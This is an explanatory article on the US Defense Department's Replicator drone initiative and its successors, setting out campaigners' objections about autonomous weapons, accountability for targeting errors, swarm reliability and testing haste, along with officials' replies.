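# Criticism of the Pentagon's Replicator Initiative by opponents of autonomous weapons, and the replies to it

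## What Replicator was, what it bought and who objected

The Replicator Initiative was a United States Defense Department effort to give American forces thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and other machines within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 as a way to deter China. Campaigners against autonomous weapons objected that a rush to buy self-directing machines in bulk would lead to machines choosing whom to kill. Pentagon officials replied that a human would stay responsible for any use of force, and that the United States needed large numbers of these machines. The department has since moved the work to other offices and asked Congress for far more money for it, so the argument continues even though the Replicator name is no longer used.

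Hicks argued that China's advantage was "mass", meaning "more ships, more missiles, more forces" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *DOD Replicator Initiative*, 2026). She proposed that the United States field "multiple thousands" of small systems in the air, on land, at sea and in space, rather than match China ship for ship. This was to happen within 18 to 24 months, which set a deadline of August 2025. In a second speech, on 6 September 2023, she described self-propelled sensor pods, ground vehicles that would carry supplies or guard bases, and satellites that would keep communications running.

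The Congressional Research Service lists three military aims behind Replicator. Spreading combat power over many cheap machines makes the loss of any one matter less, and it gives an enemy more targets to find and hit. It can also turn the cost-exchange ratio (what a defender spends to destroy an attacking system, divided by what that system cost) against the enemy, who may have to fire an expensive missile at a cheap drone.

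*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is the fullest account of how the Pentagon carried out Replicator, though Hicks, who has a stake in how the initiative is judged, wrote it with her former speechwriter. The armed services nominated systems they already had in development, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, coordinated the effort. Nobody had yet chosen the systems when Hicks gave her first speech. Replicator created no new office or procurement programme. Officials carried out steps at the same time that they would normally take in sequence, and they settled matters on secure calls instead of passing memos between headquarters for weeks.

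She also decided to publish the programme's intent but withhold most of the details, to keep them from Chinese intelligence. As a result, critics, and for some months most of Congress, had only partial information about the programme they were arguing about.

Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years, split roughly equally between them. The Congressional Research Service records $200 million in the 2024 appropriations, a request to move $300 million from other accounts and a request for $500 million for 2025. These figures probably shouldn't be added together. According to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators took money that the department had offered to move and wrote it into the 2024 act instead, and the published figure of "more than" $200 million was deliberately lower than the real one.

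### What it bought

The Pentagon called what it was buying "all-domain attritable autonomous systems", or ADA2. "Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders accept losing the machine in use. "Autonomous" is less precise, and much of the dispute comes from that. A drone that flies its route with nobody at the controls is autonomous in one ordinary sense, even if it carries only a camera. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Both sides also refer to a human "in the loop", who approves each attack, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene.

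Officials have publicly confirmed few of the systems. The Congressional Research Service lists those and two more from press reports, and the table shows what each one does.

| System | Maker | What it is | Is it a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | A loitering munition, which waits over an area and then dives on a target, destroying itself | Yes |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | A tube-launched drone that takes different payloads | Depends on the payload; Anduril also sells a version with a warhead |
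| Ghost-X | Anduril | A small helicopter-like drone with cameras | No, a scout |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | A four-rotor drone that a soldier can carry | Chiefly a scout, though it can lift other loads |
| Uncrewed boats | Not public | Surface vessels of several sizes | Unknown |
| Dive-LD (reported) | Anduril | An undersea vehicle for survey and surveillance | No |
| DroneHunter F700 (reported) | Fortem Technologies | A drone that catches other drones in a net | Only against drones |

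Only one system on this list, the Switchblade, is certainly a weapon for use against people and vehicles, and in its standard form an operator picks the target through its camera. That supports the Pentagon's side. But the list is deliberately short. Hicks and Sherman write that the systems made public were a fraction of the total, and that the second group of purchases, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024, also covered "low-cost long-range strike".

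Counting armed airframes also leaves out the software. The department hired seven companies to work on autonomy and command and control, so that machines from different makers could operate together. An official quoted by the Congressional Research Service said the purpose of such collaboration was "to create lethal effects". A scout that finds a vehicle and passes its position to a loitering munition has taken part in the attack, even if the scout is unarmed. The goal of this work is the swarm, a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate to carry out a mission. As of January 2026, the Congressional Research Service thought swarming would probably need further advances in artificial intelligence, networking or both.

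Hicks and Sherman report that the department considered more than 500 firms for Replicator and by November 2024 had made awards to over 30, three-quarters of them outside the traditional defense industry. Many had never held a Pentagon contract.

### What it delivered

The first machines reached troops in the spring of 2024, a few weeks after Hicks's office announced the first group of purchases. The Pentagon has not published a count of deliveries, so it is hard to establish how many more had arrived by the August 2025 deadline.

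People usually say that Replicator delivered "hundreds" of systems. The Congressional Research Service attributes that number to one former defense official. Hicks and Sherman cite a former military official at DIU, who said in August 2025 that "hundreds" of systems had gone to the forces by the time he left in June, and that "thousands more" were on contract and still coming off the assembly line. The two officials are probably the same man. If so, the evidence comes from one person, whose knowledge ends two months before the deadline.

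Other statements are more positive but less precise. Pete Hegseth, who became secretary of defense in January 2025, told Congress that year of "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands of systems, which is a claim of progress rather than completion. In December 2025 the head of Indo-Pacific Command, which Replicator was meant to equip, called the effort "very much alive" and said that his forces were exercising with it. By contrast, an opinion article in Defense One (2026) described a programme "limping along" by 2025 without a permanent home or steady funding. Hicks and Sherman maintain that everything was on track when they left office in January 2025, but they write "We cannot say for sure" about the final result.

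Replicator probably missed its target by the deadline, though outsiders cannot calculate by how much. Deliveries probably continued afterwards, and it may have passed the target since.

### What became of it

Hicks chose the name Replicator because she meant the method to be repeatable. In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, set a second task, Replicator 2, to protect bases and troops from small drones. Hegseth moved its resources into a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, in August 2025, and the Pentagon announced the first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

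The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire portfolio of the original effort, by then known as Replicator 1, had moved from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new unit within Special Operations Command. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that officials had been "tight-lipped" about what the group does.

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for $54.6 billion for 2027. Breaking Defense calculated the increase at about 24,000 percent in *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The request is only loosely comparable to Replicator's $1 billion. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of it was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and upkeep. That $53.6 billion also depended on a separate reconciliation bill, a kind of budget legislation that can pass the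 Senate by simple majority, and only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget.

Congress has so far declined the larger sum. By August 2026 three of the four defense committees had written their bills, and none of the bills addressed the reconciliation money, according to the budget analyst Shaun McDougal (2026), in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans*. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) has $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its November draft, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG and an additional $2 billion for the task force, spread across the armed services. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill, the size the Pentagon had planned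 on, was "not going to happen", as Newsroom America reported in *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). None of these committee texts had become law, but even the lowest figure in them for DAWG, $1 billion, would give it in one year as much as Replicator was to cost over two years.

The chain of command has changed as quickly as the budget. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth signed the Department of War's memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). ("Department of War" has been the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.) The memo put one official, the portfolio manager, in charge of developing, buying and fielding nearly all the military's drones, along with swarming software and counter-drone systems, and gave that official oversight of DAWG and the task force. The manager sets safety certification standards, decides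 when a system is ready for mass production and can halt its fielding, but has no say over how commanders use it in operations. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, but he required the manager to coordinate any changes to autonomy policy with the Pentagon's policy chief. When the memo came out, a spokesperson would not tell DefenseScoop whether anyone held the post, even on an interim basis (*Hegseth realigning DOD's scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*).

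Three months later, on 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over people and equipment that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives 1 October 2027 as the target date and says the department still needs legislation. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already voted 18 to 9 for a policy bill that would create a combatant command for autonomous systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

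Until the command exists, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it, led by Owen West, the director of DIU, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In an open letter in October, which Newsroom America summarised in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they proposed to give frontline units money and purchasing decisions, and to judge success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision".

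### Who objected

The opponents of autonomous weapons are a loose alliance. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons. Its members include Human Rights Watch, which helped to found it, and Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group that pressed the Pentagon to state outright whether Replicator would include weapons able to kill without a human decision. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*, focuses on the risk of escalation between nuclear powers. William Hartung, a researcher at the Quincy Institute and a longtime critic of military spending, objects as much to the arms industry's promises and the sums involved as to autonomy itself.

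Another set of critics, louder in Washington, wanted something close to the opposite. Their complaints were about money, speed and secrecy. Members of Congress said they could not find out what the department was buying. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, warned against paying for drones with money meant for long-range anti-ship missiles. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable" of meeting the timetable except in very limited circumstances. Industry executives who had met Hicks in California that December complained anonymously to Politico, whose headline called the plans "disorganized and confusing". Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought Replicator was too small and in April 2025 called for $5 billion a year.

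The two sets of complaints hardly overlap. The Congressional Research Service did raise one of the campaigners' questions with Congress, asking whether the Pentagon would carry out Replicator in line with its own ethical principles, its international commitments and Directive 3000.09. It devoted one sentence to this, compared with three paragraphs on money.

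## Whether Replicator hands the decision to kill to machines, and who would answer for it

Seven months after Hicks announced Replicator, Public Citizen (2024) and 13 other groups, including Win Without War and the United Church of Christ, wrote to Austin and Hicks on 26 March to ask for a statement that the initiative would not include autonomous weapons. They wanted the department to renounce such weapons altogether and offered the promise about Replicator as a fallback. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, called that promise the minimum in a press release about the letter, *No Lethal AI Weapons, 14 Groups Tell the Pentagon*. The signatories also warned about swarms and an arms race.

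Hicks had already said in a speech on 6 September 2023 that ADA2 systems and weapons "are not synonymous", since the systems had many uses "beyond delivering weapons effects". That was accurate, and several of the machines the Pentagon later named are scouts. But Klare (2023) reported in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that she also said some would be armed. The groups wanted to know whether the armed ones would choose their own targets, and she offered only a general assurance about human responsibility.

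The Pentagon declined to reply to the letter, according to *Deadly and Imminent*, a later Public Citizen report on Replicator. Public Citizen concluded that the uncertainty "exists by design" and that "all signs" pointed to killer robots. Its evidence for the second claim is thin. It quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, who told a university audience that society needs people like him who "don't lose any sleep making tools of violence". Luckey was describing his attitude to making weapons, which doesn't show who would pick the targets.

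### Why officials kept quiet

Hicks withheld Replicator's details to keep them from Chinese intelligence. But she and her speechwriter, Sherman, wanted China to know that thousands of machines were coming, and roughly when, because they thought this might deter an attack. They felt vindicated within days, when Chinese state television broadcast a segment on Replicator in which a newscaster stood beside a hologram of Hicks.

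The secrecy also caused delays. Hicks approved the first purchases in December 2023 but waited until May 2024 to announce a few of them. In between, officials wrote a guide to what was classified, which took longer than planned because DIU had no authority to classify anything. They also checked each company's cyber defences before confirming its involvement. DIU wanted to name more systems than the department ever did. Congress got more information than the public. Hicks said in August 2024 that the department had given nearly 40 briefings on Capitol Hill since the previous October.

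This explains why the Pentagon would not publish models and quantities. It is a weaker reason for ignoring the 14 groups, because Austin could have ruled out autonomous weapons without naming any products. There is a military case for refusing even that. If China knew that every American munition needed an operator's approval to attack, it would also know that jamming the radio link could stop the attack. Hicks and Sherman do not make this argument. Their main text addresses criticism over money, secrecy and feasibility, but not the objection to autonomous weapons. The passage headed "The Problem of Autonomy" is about the Air Force and Navy's reluctance to buy uncrewed aircraft.

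### What the Pentagon's rules allow

When Hicks did address the ethics of autonomous weapons, she said the Pentagon already had a settled policy on them. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," she added, according to The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense*. The policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). She had signed its current public text seven months before she announced Replicator.

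Its categories depend on who selects the target. Suppose a unit launches a loitering munition to look for mobile missile launchers along a coast. If an operator sees one launcher through the camera and orders the attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last kilometre. The same is true if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. But if the operator tells the munition to attack any launcher of a certain model that it finds, the weapon is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group. It remains autonomous even if the operator can watch and call off the attack.

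Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can change with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander who chooses the stretch of coast, the half-hour and the type of launcher for the munition to hunt may have exercised enough judgment.

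An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input, and that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Replicator's faster purchasing methods did not let it avoid these reviews, because the department applies the fielding rule to any weapon that enters operational use, however it was bought.

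Four kinds of system do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attack, provided they fire only at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only equipment
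- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment

The directive does not cover unarmed machines, so Replicator's scouts needed no senior review. Neither did the Switchblade 600 in its standard form. A drone that catches other drones in nets over a base would probably be exempt too, if someone supervised it. Officials could have bought nearly everything they have named without a senior review. This fits the Pentagon's position that Replicator stayed within well-understood limits, but it also means the review gave outsiders little reassurance about what the same machines might do later.

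The difference between a semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one can be slight. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is "intended to" attack only what an operator has selected, so the classification depends partly on how troops use it. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons capable of acting fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use.

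The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Hicks, who held that post for Replicator's first 17 months, had also set the program's deadline. There is no public evidence that she granted a waiver. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waivers.

American policy does not require a human in the loop for every lethal attack, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service writes that the policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revised directive to reporters and later advised Hicks's team on whether Replicator was feasible, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit "any particular weapon system". Public Citizen's *Deadly and Imminent* mistakenly calls the in-the-loop requirement "well-documented",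 but a few lines later it correctly argues that the phrase about appropriate judgment is "completely amenable to interpretations enabling autonomous weapons use". The groups' case for a specific promise is stronger because no existing rule kept autonomous weapons out of Replicator.

### Whether the barrier is coming down

Three months after the announcement, Bajak (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the initiative would probably force the Pentagon to decide which AI was trustworthy enough to put on weapons. He found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Officials insisted that humans would stay in control, but experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push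 people into supervisory roles, especially once swarms arrived. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, said of the present, "There's no AI running around on its own." A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal review.

It is hard to tell how much Replicator itself changed. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. The clearest change has come from later decisions. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic had refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

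On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the Pentagon had 90 days to write it. That put the deadline at 3 September, with a review every year afterwards. No new text appears to be public as of early December, though one may exist, because the law requires the secretary to tell only the defense committees about a change, within 30 days.

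A revision could tighten the rules as well as loosen them. CSIS argues that the department should treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would close a gap that matters for Replicator, whose scouts and munitions were meant to work together. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried that the rules would be loosened. He wrote to Hegseth in June about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would limit those risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force.

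His fellow Arizona senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defense bill that month to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). "Ultimate human responsibility" would not satisfy the 14 groups, which had written in 2024 that autonomous weapons were unethical "no matter whether a human is 'ultimately' responsible" for the use of force.

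### Who answers for the wrong truck

Suppose the loitering munition on the coast is in its autonomous setting. It misclassifies a civilian truck carrying steel pipes as a missile launcher and destroys the truck, killing the driver. Four people or organisations had a part in the strike.

| Who | What they knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Intelligence put launchers on that coast and few civilians; the weapon had passed its tests | To send it, where, and for how long |
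| Operator | The settings, and how the weapon had behaved in training | To launch it with that type of target loaded |
| Programmer | How often the software had mistaken trucks for launchers in tests | How certain the software had to be before it attacked |
| Manufacturer | Which vehicles the training images covered and which they left out | To sell the weapon, and what to tell the Pentagon about its limits |

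They and the officials who approved the weapon helped make the strike possible, but none of them knew the truck was there or decided to attack it. In the semi-autonomous setting, the operator would have looked at the truck on a screen and made the mistake personally.

Hicks's assurance holds if "responsible" means answerable. The department's rules make people answerable by requiring those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use them with care and within the law of war. The commander would face the inquiry, but he would be answering for deciding to send the munition. Hicks's sentence leaves open whether any human decided to strike the truck.

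It is also unclear what it would mean to answer for such a strike. The commander sent an approved weapon to a place where he had good reason to expect the enemy. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, which he lacked. The Pentagon may have accepted the error rate of the programmer's software, since it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. American law often protects military contractors that build to the government's specifications. The United States would still be responsible as a state for an unlawful strike, but quite possibly no individual would be at fault.

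The same thing happens when humans make every decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He told his commander immediately that it was his decision and his responsibility. Nothing in his account suggests negligence, so having a human make the decision does not guarantee that someone is culpable.

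The platoon did have someone who could explain why they had fired at that place. After the strike on the truck, the commander could explain only why he had sent the munition, and investigators would have to look for the rest in the software. The directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. If the Pentagon achieves that, investigators may learn why the munition selected the truck, but no person will have selected it. The accountability objection is therefore weak as a prediction about punishment, but it identifies a real change in who decides.

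Ramos opposes handing lethal decisions to machines in close ground combat, though he thinks AI could have helped him by flagging contradictions in what he was hearing. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, conditions found in much of the theatre Hicks had in mind.

### Whether it matters that a human decides

Some opponents would object even if autonomous weapons never hit the wrong target. "You're stepping over a moral line by outsourcing killing to machines," Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told The New York Times. Klare quoted her in his article on Replicator, but she said it on 27 August 2023, the day before the Pentagon announced the programme. She objects to all weapons that leave killing to machines, so her objection applies to Replicator only if the programme includes such weapons.

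Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, attacked this kind of argument in a 2023 article in the Harvard National Security Journal. He thinks that critics treat the machine too much like a person. He argues that an autonomous weapon does not decide to kill anyone, because a human has already determined which kinds of people and objects it will attack. He concedes that nobody can know in advance every target it will engage, but he sees nothing new in that. CAPTOR, a Cold War naval mine, released a torpedo at submarines that no operator had picked out, and soldiers have long practised "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at places where an enemy might be hiding. Schwarz and Renic, two ethicists who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, answered Heller in the same journal in 2025.

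Heller's other argument is that a ban on moral grounds would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. He writes that "humans are the problem, not the solution", and expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians because human soldiers are subject to overconfidence, stereotyping and many other biases.

Schwarz and Renic agree that a machine does not decide as a person does, and they object to autonomous weapons for that reason, because nobody now makes the judgment a human used to make at that point in the attack. They consider CAPTOR a poor comparison, because the new systems would use AI to identify a much wider range of targets with much more autonomy. Soldiers who fire into a treeline may not know who is there, but they understand what it means to kill someone. Schwarz and Renic also deny that their case depends on humans behaving well in war.

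On consequences, they object that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. Two of his figures for machine recognition, both close to 95 percent, come from companies' own material, one of them from a promotional video for a weapons scanner meant for places like shopping malls. This criticism of his evidence is fair, though better machines could make it outdated. Their point about the missing human judgment does not depend on how accurate the machines are. But if autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, anyone who still opposed them would have to say how many extra deaths they would accept to keep human judgment, and Heller's critics do not give a number. Readers who would accept none will side with Heller once the evidence is good enough.

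Schwarz and Renic also point out a problem with their own side's demands. They cite a Bloomberg report on Project Maven, an American military programme that uses AI to suggest targets, in which a human signs off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. That person is still in the loop, so the Pentagon could have given the 14 groups their promise about Replicator and still operated its munitions this way.

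## Whether cheap autonomous systems and swarms can be relied on

An operator who approves a target every 45 seconds has to trust the software that proposed it, and Replicator's opponents doubted that such software was reliable. Klare reported in October 2023 that many analysts thought the software was unfinished and "could lead to catastrophic accidents" if the Pentagon rushed it into use. Public Citizen warned that drones in a swarm would coordinate "in ways not foreseen by humans", and accused the Pentagon of accepting "lower testing thresholds for new weapons systems".

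These claims are separate, and evidence for one may not support the others. A single drone can fail in smoke or under jamming, and a group can malfunction even when every drone in it works. Hurried testing can leave both kinds of fault undiscovered until a war, though it doesn't cause them.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures and works best on scenes that resemble them. Battlefield scenes often don't, partly because the enemy deliberately changes how things look. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, recalls that US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding under cardboard boxes or posing as trees. In Ukraine, both armies set out inflatable and plywood decoys. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer whose paper the Carnegie Endowment published in August, thinks current software recognises familiar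 types of military equipment reasonably well. It has more trouble telling a working vehicle from a wrecked one, or a combatant from a civilian.

Cheap drones are at a particular disadvantage because they can't carry heavy computers, batteries or sensors. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions.

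Engineers can get round a jammed radio link by letting the drone navigate and finish the attack alone. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes remain imprecise. But recognition errors become more dangerous without an operator who might notice that the target is a decoy.

### What a swarm adds

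Drones in a swarm share what they see, so one drone's mistake can spread to others. If one drone mistakes a truck loaded with pipes for a missile launcher and passes on the truck's position, others may fly there and report a launcher too.

The value of agreement among drones depends on whether they make mistakes independently. Suppose the software mistakes one truck in 20 for a launcher. If three drones erred independently, all three would be wrong about only one truck in 8,000. But drones that run the same software and look at the same truck through the same haze will tend to make the same mistake, so the true figure could be close to one in 20. Agreement among three drones may therefore give a commander little more evidence than one drone would. Replicator's plan to mix machines from different makers could reduce this problem, because their sensors and software would differ, but it also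 creates a new one, because the different programs have to exchange messages correctly.

There is little direct evidence about how large swarms behave in war. Steckler describes swarming in Ukraine as immature, with at least one pilot still in control, and quotes the head of a Ukrainian drone-autonomy company who in January 2026 called the state of the technology "overstated". Public Citizen objected to something the Pentagon wanted to build, and nobody has shown that Replicator delivered it.

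### How many targets people can check

Public Citizen also argued that the number of machines would make human supervision "far less practicable or effective". Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 drones each propose one target within two minutes, and 20 operators take 30 seconds to review each proposal. Each operator could review four proposals in that time, so together they could review 80 of the 1,000, or 8 percent.

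The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change | What the operators can review in time |
|---|---|
| None | 80 of 1,000 proposals |
| A review takes 10 seconds | 240 of 1,000 |
| Ten drones report each target and software merges the duplicates | 80 of 100 |
| The proposals arrive over 25 minutes | All 1,000 |
| There are 250 operators | All 1,000 |

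The critics' case is strongest if the drones' proposals arrive all at once and each concerns a different object, and weaker if the drones are spread out over hours or many of them find the same few ships.

The rule the drones follow determines what happens to the other 920 proposals. With a human in the loop, the drones must wait for approval, so 920 of them circle without attacking and the military loses most of the benefit of having sent so many. With a human on the loop, the drones attack unless someone objects, so 920 attacks go ahead without anyone having looked at them.

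Commanders can avoid the bottleneck by approving targets in advance. The 20 operators could each spend the two minutes studying one stretch of coast and then authorise attacks on any missile launcher there. That takes the same 2,400 seconds in total and covers every drone. But the drones would count as autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, and the operators would have judged 20 places rather than 1,000 objects. Their control would be limited by their knowledge of what else was on that coast. This might be adequate for warships in an empty sea, but much less so for vehicles on a road that civilians also use.

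### How the machines have performed

Klare's article on Replicator quoted Brett Darcey, a vice president of the drone company Shield AI, warning that "we're still years away". Darcey was talking about the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, a high-performance drone meant to accompany crewed planes, not small expendable machines. But his reasoning also applies to them. He said the software and the aircraft had to arrive together, and that people had to test the software enough to trust it.

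In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported a similar problem in Replicator. Some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them, according to extracts in Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. Others were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in the numbers needed. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025), another account of the Journal's findings, mentions a boat that drifted after its steering failed.

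The best-documented accidents happened in Navy tests of uncrewed boats in the summer of 2025. In July, a boat stalled off California, and a second boat ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. Reuters obtained video of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave and riding up. Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another uncrewed vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain fell into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention.

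A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. DIU, which had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The failures are a small example of the trouble that can arise when different companies' products have to work together, though two boats are not a swarm. Tests are meant to find such faults, and the Pentagon told Reuters that these were part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

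The Switchblade, Replicator's one confirmed attack weapon, underperformed in Ukraine, which Steckler attributes to limited early testing that left it unprepared for Russian jamming. He presents this as a lesson from Replicator, but the United States began sending Switchblades to Ukraine in 2022, before the initiative existed. Its poor performance there is better evidence that Replicator chose a weapon with a known weakness than that Replicator's haste caused the weakness.

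All these are failures of machinery, communications or navigation. Prototype drones also crashed, failed to launch or missed their targets in exercises in Alaska that summer. Responsible Statecraft's account is brief, but these seem to be failures of the same kind, since missing a target is different from choosing the wrong one. The lack of known cases in which software chose the wrong target is only weak reassurance, because an operator picks the Switchblade's target and its software has had little opportunity to make that mistake.

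One official assessment might have settled more of this, but it is classified. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, said in its *Project Announcement* (2024) that it would assess how effectively the services and DIU had chosen systems for Indo-Pacific Command. On 2 September 2025 it listed the resulting report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), on its website by title only, and there is no redacted version. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Congressional Research Service had warned that a lack of information could raise doubts about whether the department had properly analysed what Replicator could do.

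### Whether haste meant carelessness

Hicks answered the charge of haste in an August 2024 speech, saying, "We know what acquisition malpractice looks like, and Replicator isn't it." She said that running steps in parallel was not "concurrency", the practice of building a weapon before its design is finished.

Her main example was the secure calls on which several headquarters confirmed at once that troops needed a system. These calls saved time without reducing what anyone learned about a drone's safety, so the example answers critics who thought speed must mean skipped approvals. It doesn't show how long anyone flew the drones before buying them or whether anyone tested them against jamming, and Hicks and Sherman give no test results in their history.

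The Journal's finding about unfinished systems is also somewhat at odds with the speech, although choosing an unfinished system is not the same as mass-producing it. Aditi Kumar, DIU's former second-in-command, defended the mix of finished and unfinished systems. "Let's scale what's scalable, and then let's find other technology that might be promising," she told the Journal, in remarks that the radio station WJBC carried.

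Slow testing has drawbacks too. Steckler describes the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter that first flew a year after its 2012 contract but was not ready for operations until 2019. The Navy decided to get rid of it in 2024. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

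That works for faults soldiers can see, in a war where they use the weapon every day. Replicator was meant for a war that had not started, so troops in the Pacific might not discover that its systems were vulnerable to jamming until the first battle. Soldiers may also never learn that a drone killed the wrong person, even if they quickly notice when one fails to arrive.

### Losing a drone and hitting the wrong target

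Defenders of Replicator point out that commanders accept in advance that they will lose attritable systems, so the crash of a small drone is an ordinary expense rather than the scandal it would be for a fighter jet. This is a good answer to complaints about drones that sink or crash, at least if the drones are cheap. But Responsible Statecraft puts the price of a Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000.

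When a cheap drone is lost, the loss falls on the military that chose to risk it. This does not answer complaints about wrong targets, because a drone that hits the wrong truck harms a driver who never agreed to the risk.

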